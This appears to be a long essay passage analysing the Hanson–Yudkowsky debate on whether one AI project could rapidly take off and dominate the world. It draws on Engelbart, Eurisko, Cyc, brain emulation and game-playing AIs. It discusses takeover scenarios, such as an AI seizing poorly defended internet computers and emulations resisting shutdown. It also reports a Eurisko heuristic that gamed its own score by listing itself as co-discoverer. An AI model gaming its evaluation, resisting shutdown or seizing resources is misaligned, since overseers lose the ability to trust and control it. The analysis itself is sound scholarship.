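The next day, Hanson named someone who had come close to carrying out such a plan. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, wrote a long report on using computers to make people better at solving hard problems. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because his researchers would be writing programs themselves, so each improvement would help them make the next. He called this "bootstrapping", according to the Computer History Museum, and hoped people would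 also share their refinements with others. He expected large gains, and a fictional researcher in his report says three people working together on such a system are perhaps ten times as effective as three people without one.

Engelbart's funding began in 1963. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, everyone in his laboratory, including the managers, worked with the new tools. In December 1968 he demonstrated the tools to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. It was the first public showing of a computer mouse, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. By 1969 he had a team of some 30 people (Bardini and Friedewald 2002, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*).

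Hanson thought Engelbart's team had nearly ideal conditions for a takeoff, because Engelbart had understood very early how computers could make people better at improving computers, and then had years to act on this with a skilled team. Engelbart himself never suggested that his team might take over the world. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. As far as Hanson could tell, the team's tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

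Hanson doubted that a few more big ideas, or even a trip through time to see modern software demonstrated, would have helped Engelbart's team. He thought most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. If he was right, a small team of AIs working alone would be short of these insights, just as UberTool would.

Hanson had no measurements of the team's productivity, and nobody can test his guess about time travel. The history of the laboratory's email is better evidence for his view. Bardini and Friedewald found that simpler, less powerful mail programs spread across ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, while the laboratory's mail system never caught on elsewhere. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) then redesigned Engelbart's system to be easier to use. Engelbart had many of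 the right ideas, but other people did much of the work of turning them into tools the public wanted.

### What lets one competitor pull ahead

Hanson gave a more general explanation in "Friendliness Factors", which lists what decides how far the best competitor finishes ahead. The factors include information leaks, a few crucial design choices, and whether winning once makes it easier to win again. A lead also shrinks when firms buy parts from each other, because a winner's success then enriches its suppliers.

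Engelbart's laboratory was badly placed on nearly every item on Hanson's list. It showed its best work to a thousand potential rivals, several of its veterans left for PARC in 1970 and 1971, and it bought its computers from outside manufacturers. So its failure to pull ahead is what we would expect from that list, but a company as secretive as UberTool would have avoided some of these problems.

Yudkowsky cited the advantage from earlier wins, recursivity and how much the competitors' designs differ to explain why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had not. He also noted that many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the internet could keep other AIs from using them.

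### A mouse that raises its user's IQ

Yudkowsky's first reaction to Engelbart as a candidate for world domination was "What on Earth? With a mouse?" He took the idea more seriously after reading the start of Engelbart's 1962 report. He replied on 26 November in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of people's thinking a computer could help with. Cutting and pasting on a screen is much easier than retyping a page, but most of a writer's work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does by processes the writer cannot see or adjust. If Engelbart overestimated the typewriter's share of the effort of writing by a factor of ten, an improvement he expected to be 20% would turn out to be 2%. Computers would likewise help less than he expected with inventing better computer tools if people do most of their inventing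 away from the computer.

In an earlier post, Yudkowsky had estimated the advantage from Engelbart's computers at about 10%. Hanson found this hard to believe and asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, "even at the task of creating better computer tools". Yudkowsky replied that office work was irrelevant because he cared only about gains that people can reinvest in making further tools. He wrote that "we would have had a situation on our hands" if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point, but he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

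Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined users as capable as himself. He cited the shutdown menu in Windows Vista, which 43 people at Microsoft influenced over more than a year. They produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu. He argued that no software yet written could turn an average user into an Engelbart.

His other argument concerns how much of its own progress a team produces, and it does not depend on anything about the brain. Suppose a share *s* of the progress that a team uses comes from its own work, and the rest comes from outside. If the team becomes *g* times as productive, its overall pace is multiplied by

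1 − s + s × g

Yudkowsky took the case where *s* is 1% and *g* is 1.5, which speeds up the team's progress by only half a percent. To double its pace, the team would have to become 101 times as productive. Engelbart depended on chip makers for his hardware and on the power company for electricity, and he could not improve either from inside his laboratory. Yudkowsky thought the feedback would still have been too weak even if Engelbart had made his own chips. But he concluded that a foom requires most of the work that drives it to happen inside one project.

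The next day he applied this to molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Such a factory could make its own parts and solar cells, so its owners would depend much less on trade. Yet he was willing to believe that nobody would gain a sudden advantage from it. Factories might make 25% of their own parts at first, then 50%, 90% and 99%, with rival countries close behind at every stage, and designing useful products would stay hard even when making them was easy. An AI project could become independent of human researchers just as gradually.

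### An excuse or a cause

"Insufficiently recursive" could be the kind of excuse Hanson had warned about in June, because it lets Yudkowsky dismiss the best-known attempt at a self-improving team while keeping his forecast for AI.

He had already drawn the distinction between better tools and better minds in June, however, so he did not invent it to deal with Engelbart. He also named a cause that one can look for, which is how much each new tool speeds up work on the next. His estimates were much weaker than the distinction, because he had read only part of Engelbart's report, admitted that he was "reading heavily between the lines", and had no data for the figures of 10% or 2%. Hanson also asked why only changes to the design of a mind should count as recursive, since whenever people learn to change something new, they gain more ways to improve everything else.

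Bardini and Friedewald give a third explanation for the collapse, based on users, sponsors and management. In 1967 Engelbart volunteered to run an information centre for ARPANET, which dismayed his staff. He hoped its users would adopt his system, but most of them wanted a library. In 1972 he made the staff attend weekly meetings on personal and organisational development, which exposed widespread frustration with his leadership. Some then took a self-help course called Erhard Seminars Training, and he offered to pay half the fee. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, ended its funding in 1974, and SRI sold the project in 1977.

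Without money or its best engineers, the laboratory would have stalled however good its tools were, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether the loop could have worked. A November 1973 memo by a staff member, Donald Wallace, is slightly better evidence. He wrote that most people thought a breakthrough in computer programming was still necessary and perhaps long overdue. Programming was the skill Engelbart had wanted to improve first, and a decade of bootstrapping had evidently not transformed it. But Wallace was hardly neutral, since he described the laboratory in the same memo as an experiment that Engelbart was running on his own staff.

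Engelbart could have collected better evidence. He had once favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he thought a small group should simply start building, and do more science if no gains were obvious after a year or so. A proper test would have been to give one group of programmers the new tools and a similar group the old ones, ask both to build the next version, and repeat this for several generations. If the first group's lead kept growing with each generation, the loop would be strong.

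Even this experiment could not settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because both expected the loop to be weak while people did the thinking. Hanson expected it to stay weak with an AI in the laboratory, since the AI would still lack the small insights of a large community, whereas Yudkowsky expected it to become strong once the tool could do the inventing. A test would require giving a team a tool that can take over most of the design work, then seeing whether the team still falls behind when it stops learning from outsiders.

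The answer depends partly on whether good designs follow a pattern. *Landscape shrouded in clouds* (2025) compares innovation to a search across different kinds of terrain. If the quality of every design is random, reasoning doesn't help and someone has to try each one. If the terrain follows a hidden pattern, a good thinker can work out from a few trials where the best designs lie, even far from those already tried. Hanson's thousands of users help most on the first kind of terrain, while an AI working alone would do best on the second.

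### No one place to improve

In 2014 Hanson returned to the subject after reading *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a system that passes a "crossover", after which it improves mainly through its own efforts. Bostrom thought its rise from there would more likely take minutes to years than decades, and that a single project could well end up in control. Hanson asked how one project, with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, could become better at innovation than everyone else combined.

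Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over a great many of them. In his view, brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, parts that each do a particular job well. A system that performs well broadly probably needs thousands of good modules, so a much better system needs much better versions of a great many of them. Hanson thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons or rockets could manage. In his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen a choice of overall architecture make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

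He also pointed out that everyone else is already trying to improve software and can use better software to do it, so this feedback speeds up the whole industry and does not by itself give one project a lead. A project that keeps its advances secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up the income from selling them.

Hanson compared the idea of foom to how someone in the year 1000 might have imagined "industry" after hearing that it was coming and involved iron and coal. They might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop, then waving it about in the town square and ordering everyone to bow. Industry actually took thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places. Hanson expected intelligence to be similar, with "no one place to improve it".

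The comparison is less persuasive for machines that can be copied. A blacksmith can do only one person's work, while a project with a capable AI could run thousands of copies, each working on a different module. It would still need enough computers to run them and ways to check their work. One reader replied to Hanson that a new way of organising things can matter more than many small improvements, and gave the example of the shipping container, a simple metal box that transformed trade. But ports had to install new cranes and companies had to agree on standard sizes, which took many years and involved many firms.

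A more serious objection is that a single learning method might produce thousands of modules. Anyone who improved that method would improve all of them together, so there would be one place to improve intelligence after all. Hanson had anticipated this objection, and thought that a project could be much better at learning only by being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. The history of AI is evidence against his view. Econlib's *Learning the bitter lesson in 2026* describes how general methods that use more and more computation have beaten systems built on human expertise, as the computer scientist Richard Sutton had argued. This removes much of the need to perfect each module by hand, but it does not help a small team in a basement, because the computation is expensive.

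Abilities can also jump when innovation is steady. A clock with one gear missing does not keep time, and a small final step makes it work. Perhaps most mental tasks depend on a few shared abilities, such as learning from what other people know. As these approach the human level, an AI might begin to beat people at many tasks within a short time. Hanson accepted a threshold like this for brain emulations, because one that almost works is not very useful. But a threshold explains why progress would be sudden better than it explains why one project would get far ahead. If a rival is two months from the same final step, the outcome depends on how much the first project can do in those two months.

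### How lumpy is innovation?

Hanson restated his case in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a society of brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Hanson argued that people who expect a local explosion must believe that one team will be the first to find an undiscovered, very powerful set of innovations in AI architecture and will keep it secret for long enough. He compared this to a comic-book plot in which a villain's AI turns itself into a super-genius in a hidden laboratory. He listed fifteen reasons for doubt, including that new architectures have mattered only modestly in 60 years of AI research and that a few geniuses do not produce most scientific progress.

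One reader complained that the works Hanson cited supported these claims much less strongly than he implied, and Muehlhauser agreed. Another, J. Storrs Hall, also thought foom unlikely but expected a different kind of feedback. He wrote that once AI visibly worked, money and talent would pour in, as they did into aviation after the Wright brothers showed their aeroplane in Paris. That would speed progress for everyone, as in Hanson's forecast of a global takeoff.

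Several of Hanson's fifteen reasons concern our ancestors. He argued that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that people succeeded mainly by sharing culture, which may need only a small change in the brain to get started. Yudkowsky, however, suggested in *New report* that brains kept growing because each increase in size had become more valuable, presumably thanks to better wiring. If so, a better design made all further growth more valuable, which is the kind of improvement Hanson considered rare. But larger brains could also have become more valuable because there was more culture to learn.

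Hanson later focused mostly on lumpiness, his term for the extent to which progress comes in a few large pieces instead of many small ones. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, he wrote that unusually lumpy progress was the main reason he could see to expect one AI team to jump far ahead. He added that a vast literature finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says citations show that academic progress is not lumpy in any field.

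Citations measure how much attention a paper gets from other researchers, and a widely cited paper may not make any machine much more capable. The studies of innovation are more relevant, but they describe what usually happens. Foom requires only one exceptional advance, and Hanson allowed that bigger advances occasionally happen. His evidence therefore supports a low probability but doesn't show how low it should be.

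In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI able to improve itself would progress in a lumpy way. If each had a one in ten chance, all three would occur together one time in a thousand if they were independent, but one time in a hundred if the first two always occurred together. In 2008, Hanson had put the chance of foom below about one in a hundred.

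## Eurisko, Cyc and brain emulation as rival routes to machine intelligence

Engelbart's loop always ran through people. In 2008 the best-known attempt to run such a loop inside a program was Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had conceived in 1976. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been "wasting his life" on Cyc, a vast store of hand-written facts. Hanson drew the opposite lesson from Lenat's career, answering that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should listen to what Lenat had learned from it. Hanson himself expected brain emulation to reach human level before either kind of program.

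### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting function, and another was to look for extreme cases. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how AM inverted multiplication to get divisors, looked for numbers with as few divisors as possible, and so found the primes. After about 200 discoveries it began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Its share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

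Lenat blamed the heuristics, which he had written for sets and which suited numbers badly. In Eurisko he therefore stored each heuristic like any other concept, as a record with labelled slots, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives an example. Under one rule, anything that had often succeeded was worth generalising. Eurisko applied this rule to a successful heuristic called H12 and changed an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version's conditions marked it as relevant much more often, but it never was, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It kept one that forbade this kind of change.

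Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship involves about 50 choices, so nobody could try every design. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Its opponents mostly brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, four exchanges of fire left the opponent with one ship and Eurisko with 46. Eurisko won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

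Much of Eurisko's success came from flaws in the game. When a ship's crew was hit, for example, the number of people aboard fell to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat also helped a good deal by removing bad rules each morning and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first win and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. His help weakens Eurisko as an example of self-improvement, because a foom would require the AI to sort good rules from bad itself.

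In mathematics the loop achieved less. Eurisko evaluated a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Eleven were useful new heuristics, but Lenat found no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Whenever the program changed its own control code, it introduced bugs. Lenat eventually discovered that one new heuristic had risen almost to the maximum score by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. He had to put part of the code where Eurisko could not change it.

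Lenat attributed the difficulty to how his programs stored ideas. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Heuristics could take up more than a page, and the same changes nearly always ruined them. The changes began to work only after he split the heuristics into many small slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to three. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown therefore emphasise the role of representation in forming theories.

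### Architecture or knowledge

Yudkowsky thought Eurisko stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further improvements. In his atomic pile analogy, k was below 1. The program changed itself blindly or by simple rules, and it lacked what he called insight, the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. Its poor results with page-long heuristics fit this explanation well. But explaining every stalled program by a lack of insight requires a way to tell in advance how much insight is enough, and he did not offer one.

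Lenat came to think that learning programs needed more knowledge. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that such programs had failed to scale up because they started with so little, since "the more we know, the more we can learn". Hanson agreed in "I Heart Cyc", posted on 1 December 2008, where he took the lesson of Eurisko to be that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He pointed out that this would make a foom less plausible if it depended on discovering a better architecture.

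Eurisko is weaker support for the claim that knowledge matters more than architecture than Hanson suggested. Lenat's breakthrough came from redesigning how the program stored its heuristics, and in 1983 he wrote that a suitable representation was even more necessary than new heuristics. Representation is closer to architecture than to knowledge. Hanson and Yudkowsky were also both taking an inside view here, since each interpreted a single program through his own theory of what makes a mind learn.

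### A million facts by hand

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted it to contain what writers assume their readers already know. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. A program needs such facts to understand ordinary sentences. In "The box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen.

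Cyc stores these facts as statements in formal logic and combines them to reach conclusions. Under one general rule, two professions are more or less unrelated unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand short statements classify the jobs. Cyc therefore doesn't need a separate rule for each pair of jobs, such as one stating that surgeons are rarely masons. Every statement belongs to one or more contexts and holds there only by default. For example, people can usually see each other's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The staff at first gave each statement a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, so Cyc now compares the arguments for and against a conclusion.

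Lenat planned to have people enter about a million statements, after which Cyc would know enough to start reading and learning for itself in the mid-1990s. This was a feedback loop too, because knowledge makes it easier to gain more. Lenat reports an early sign of this in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*. His team needed about four hours to describe a group of medical professions, then only nine minutes to describe educational ones, because they could copy the medical entries and replace patients with students.

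Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before. Cyc could perhaps still count and check simple axioms for consistency, but he considered the rest "bogus". Even a chimpanzee, whose brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, can learn to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" without learning any geography. He would not have feared Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of the moon.

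Hanson objected that a person would fail too, since nobody can hold a conversation if every word they hear and speak becomes a random string. He also saw no reason to limit AI research to what chimpanzees can do. He said "surely we just don't know" whether answering encyclopedia questions is the best weak ability to start from.

Yudkowsky's test of renaming the symbols proves less than he thought. If someone renames them all consistently, Cyc can still draw every conclusion it drew before, and only its users are confused. The same is true of today's language models, which represent words by arbitrary numbers and learn from human text how they fit together. Yudkowsky's stronger objection was that Cyc could not sense, act, make decisions or reason about probabilities, so it had few ways to find out that a fact was wrong. Lenat partly shared the worry about symbols. He said that ordinary expert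 systems only manipulate tokens according to rules, and hoped that half a million common-sense facts would supply what was missing. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether any number of linked tokens could do that.

### What became of Cyc

Cyc kept growing, but it never reached the point of teaching itself. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the total at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. These figures allow a rough test of Lenat's theory that knowledge greatly speeds up learning. In 1995 he reported about a million hand-written axioms from a hundred person-years, or 10,000 per person-year. The later totals work out at 15,000. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but if Lenat was right, the labour needed for each new fact should have fallen by much more than a third.

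Hanson conceded part of this after the Jane Street debate in 2011. He wrote that Cyc still did not learn fast, and that it might have too little content or Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. But he continued to believe that content was the main obstacle. Yudkowsky had said at the debate that each passing year counted further against Cyc.

Companies did find uses for Cyc. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the firm Lucid was using it to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies, and aimed to give doctors a chain of reasons for each choice. Lenat died in Austin on 31 August 2023. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) wholeheartedly agreed with him that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. Hanson had expected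 serious AI projects to import such knowledge from Cyc, but the leading systems got it from human text. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc ever had general intelligence, and adds that the secrecy of Lenat's company made matters worse.

An outside view would have served Hanson better here. By 2008 Cyc was more than ten years late in learning for itself, as research on the planning fallacy would lead one to expect. Lenat had joked that machine understanding of language had been ten years away ever since people began working on it. Hanson knew that Cyc held only a small fraction of common sense, and said it gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI any time soon. But he judged the project by whether its theory of learning was plausible, and gave little weight to its record. Lenat was more cautious about his own chances. He wrote in 1995 that he had started "knowing we had little chance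 of success". Erdem (2023), announcing his death in *Douglas B. Lenat*, quotes a remark in which he recommends taking even a 2–10% chance of changing how the world works.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation avoids the argument about architecture and knowledge, because the brain already has both. It requires a scan that records the brain's cells and their connections, models of how each type of cell behaves, and a computer powerful enough to run the emulation, but it doesn't require anyone to understand how the brain thinks.

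Hanson took an outside view when he used technological trends to estimate that brain emulation would arrive between 2028 and 2068. He also took an outside view when he relied on older researchers in expecting hand-coded AI to take longer. His belief that a copy of a brain's parts would think like the original was an inside view, since nobody had ever emulated a brain.

In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would try to build a brain emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, but eventually one would produce an emulation that was sane and cooperative. He could not imagine many different ways to do it, so he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would then make its emulations cheaper by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be hard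 to find. It would start to sell them as workers once they cost less than human wages, though regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them. The world economy would then speed up. The winners might make trillions, and one country might dominate as Britain once had, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world.

Carl Shulman replied in a guest post, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", that the leading project would have a better use for its emulations than selling them. It could copy its own best engineers and set them to work on improving emulation. They would already know the project, they could study at high speed, and they would cost less than new staff. From then on, progress would depend on computers and no longer on the supply of experts. He expressed this as

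ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As research makes emulations more efficient, e rises. The research doubles at a steady pace only if e rises in proportion to s, and the pace then depends on h. If the research doubles once a year and a government gives the project a thousand times as much hardware, the doubling time falls to about nine hours. Shulman thought that governments could provide this hardware from their countries' server farms, and would seize the technology if a private firm had it.

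This is a good answer to Hanson's estimate of the lead, because a year is a long time for a project whose staff think and multiply that fast. But e cannot keep rising in proportion to s, because running a given brain takes some minimum amount of computation, and Hanson expected the easy savings to run out early. To go further, the engineers would have to redesign the mind, which requires the understanding that emulation had let them do without. So Shulman made a strong case that one project could make a large burst of progress, but a weaker case that the progress would continue. The burst alone might be enough if it gave that project a decisive military advantage.

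Hanson admitted something close to this a week later in "Total Tech Wars". He wrote that if a group made the last breakthrough in modelling the brain when computers were already cheap, it could become enormously rich, and if it believed it was in a total war, it might turn its lead into overwhelming military power. But he thought this was true of any technology that could bring someone very large gains, and that describing competition over a technology as a war can help to start one. Yudkowsky answered that a technology can give one party the option of taking over, however people describe it. James Miller, the other guest writer, suggested that they were talking about different periods, Hanson about the arrival of emulations and Yudkowsky about the eve of an intelligence explosion. Both could be right if the gap between the two was long, but in Shulman's scenario it would be very short.

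Shulman's second post, "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", questioned whether Hanson's competitive economy would be stable. Cheap copying would drive wages down to the cost of running an emulation. When a better-trained worker appeared, its copies would outbid millions of others for hardware, and the others would be shut down. Shulman doubted that they would accept this, since copies of one person could easily trust each other and organise. Hanson replied that hunters would have found farming just as repugnant, but the groups that took it up prevailed. He argued that people will mind death less when life is cheap to create. Past transitions do show that customs can change a great deal, but none involved a million identical allies who all faced being shut down.

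### How far emulation has got

Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 another team mapped a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000. Also in 2025, the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and more than a million times the volume of that mouse sample.

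The step from worm to fly brain took 38 years and required about nine doublings in the number of neurons, or one every 4.3 years. Reaching a human brain would take another 19 doublings, which at that pace would end early in the next century, well after 2068. Two data points are a very poor basis for a trend, and better software for tracing neurons could shorten the time needed a great deal.

A map is also only part of an emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the fly's brain from its wiring, using the same simple model for nearly every neuron, and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. That supports Hanson's view that copying the parts can work. But by 2025, almost four decades after the worm's map appeared, nobody had used it to reproduce everything the worm does.

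Hanson's dates for emulation may still be right. His expectation that emulation would come before other kinds of AI has held up much worse, and the outside view contributed to the error. The older researchers he relied on were judging how long it would take people to write an intelligent program by hand. Their experience had little bearing on programs that acquire most of their abilities through training.

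## AlphaGo Zero and how much AI needs human knowledge

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street in 2011, they disagreed about how much an AI would depend on what people already knew. Hanson thought a mind's power comes mainly from its content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has collected. He compared a mind to a city. Someone could build a New York in the desert with better-placed roads and subways, but few people would move there, because a city is good when lots of people in it do lots of specific things. He also expected that if some humans were given a better brain architecture and left alone in a forest, the rest of us would outcompete them because of everything society has built up since people first had language.

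Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees have skills people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but that this extra knowledge doesn't make them better than us at any science. Kanzi, an ape who grew up around researchers, picked up some human skills just by watching them teach his mother, but he never learned to do science. People already invent far faster than natural selection does, and Yudkowsky thought a better architecture could bring another such speed-up.

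In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI works some things out for itself but also takes a great deal of human knowledge from the internet. He and Hanson both thought human knowledge was useful, but they disagreed about whether the need for it would hold a newcomer back. Yudkowsky said that Hanson's argument required there to be "no master trick to learning or producing content". The board game Go provided the first good test of the part about producing content.

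### Go without human games

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games.

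AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that estimates, for any position, which moves are promising and who will win. A search procedure uses these estimates to look ahead, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would. The program plays whole games against itself this way, and training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the search's choice of moves and to the actual winner. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. This feedback loop is limited because the learning procedure itself never changes.

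In the first run, the program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in about three days. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones like a beginner. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. It rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use and came to prefer some that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that are among the first things human players learn.

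The team also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught program did, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. After a second training run of 40 days and 29 million games, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning method and type of network, but it had started from human games and used some hand-written features. Its human start evidently gave it no lasting advantage, but the match doesn't prove that human games did any harm, since the two programs may have differed in size and length of training.

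People still contributed a good deal to AlphaGo Zero. They gave it the rules, which let it simulate any sequence of moves perfectly, and they drew on years of research into learning and search. The network's design came from image recognition. When the team compared network designs on the same set of games, switching to this newer design added over 600 points to the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead wins about 999 games in a thousand. These gains are good evidence that architecture can matter a great deal, at least within one game.

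AlphaGo Zero still needed a lot of experience, however. Silver and colleagues write that people built up their knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years, and the program played nearly five million. One person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to match that. The program's great advantage was that a computer uses very few resources to play a game of Go, and few things in the world are as easy to practise.

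### The exchange of 2017

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the result as evidence for his side. Hanson had expected the need for accumulated knowledge to prevent rapid gains, yet AlphaGo Zero played better without relying on the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky summarised his earlier position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and wrote that this seemed to be right. Hanson had also expected AI companies to depend on components from a large market of specialised suppliers, but DeepMind had built something much simpler. Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to being far better than all of them in about two years, without the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had argued about in 2008.

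He admitted that Go is a closed system that suits self-play, and that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI. He had also lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". That fairly describes the direction of the evidence, but it also means his own model had not predicted the result.

Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system could gain on the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy's. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He saw AlphaGo Zero as a new tool of this kind, and he had never claimed that people had found them all. After earlier progress in Go, he had already agreed that a small team working in secret can make a big advance in one product, but he still expected a system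 as broad as a human mind to need a great many tools.

Several readers thought he was treating the result as no evidence at all. He answered with a comparison to terrorism. A big attack is some evidence that attacks are getting worse, but every quiet day is evidence that they aren't, and even at a constant rate a big one will happen now and then. A striking new tool is likewise weak evidence about how important such tools will be in the long run.

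Hanson was right that success at one game is weak evidence about an economy. But he could use the comparison to dismiss any number of striking results, as long as each came as a surprise. His view needed a test it could fail, and he proposed looking at how complex the strongest and broadest systems actually are. One reader made the test more specific by asking for long-run data in which AI systems become more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson has also told AI Impacts that he might change his mind if big, lumpy innovations greatly improved a system's performance.

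Yudkowsky argued in turn that if Hanson's new defence was that some facts about the real world are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks, then people should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

### Chess, StarCraft and Dota

DeepMind soon applied a more general version of the method to Go, chess, and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), adapting earlier chess programs to anything else took a lot of human work. The new method did not need that work, which makes it broader than Hanson's word "tool" suggests. But in all three games, both players see the whole board and a computer can simulate every move exactly.

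The evidence from video games is more mixed. The developers' own reports show that the leading StarCraft program had to start from human games, but they do not show this for the leading Dota program. Some accounts of the debate say that both programs had to, which would support Hanson.

StarCraft II is a war game in which players see only part of the map and choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes AlphaStar, a program first trained to imitate recordings of human games. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Different versions of AlphaStar then played each other for 44 days, and it rose above 99.8%. During these games, the training still penalized AlphaStar for departing from human play and sometimes rewarded it for following a strategy from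 a human recording.

The team's reason for this was that a program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to stumble on the long series of correct decisions that would make aircraft worthwhile. In a smaller experiment, on one map and with one match-up, a version that used all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while a version without any reached 149, below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent. A much longer run might have closed some of the gap between the two versions.

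The AI company OpenAI (2018) stated that its program for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, used "no human data" and began with random parameters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, after ten months of training. But the developers supplied knowledge in other ways. They wrote scripts that decided which items to buy, and they limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters. They also used their familiarity with Dota to choose what to reward besides victory, such as collecting resources. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in an earlier one-against-one version, training was about ten times slower and the program reached only semi-professional level.

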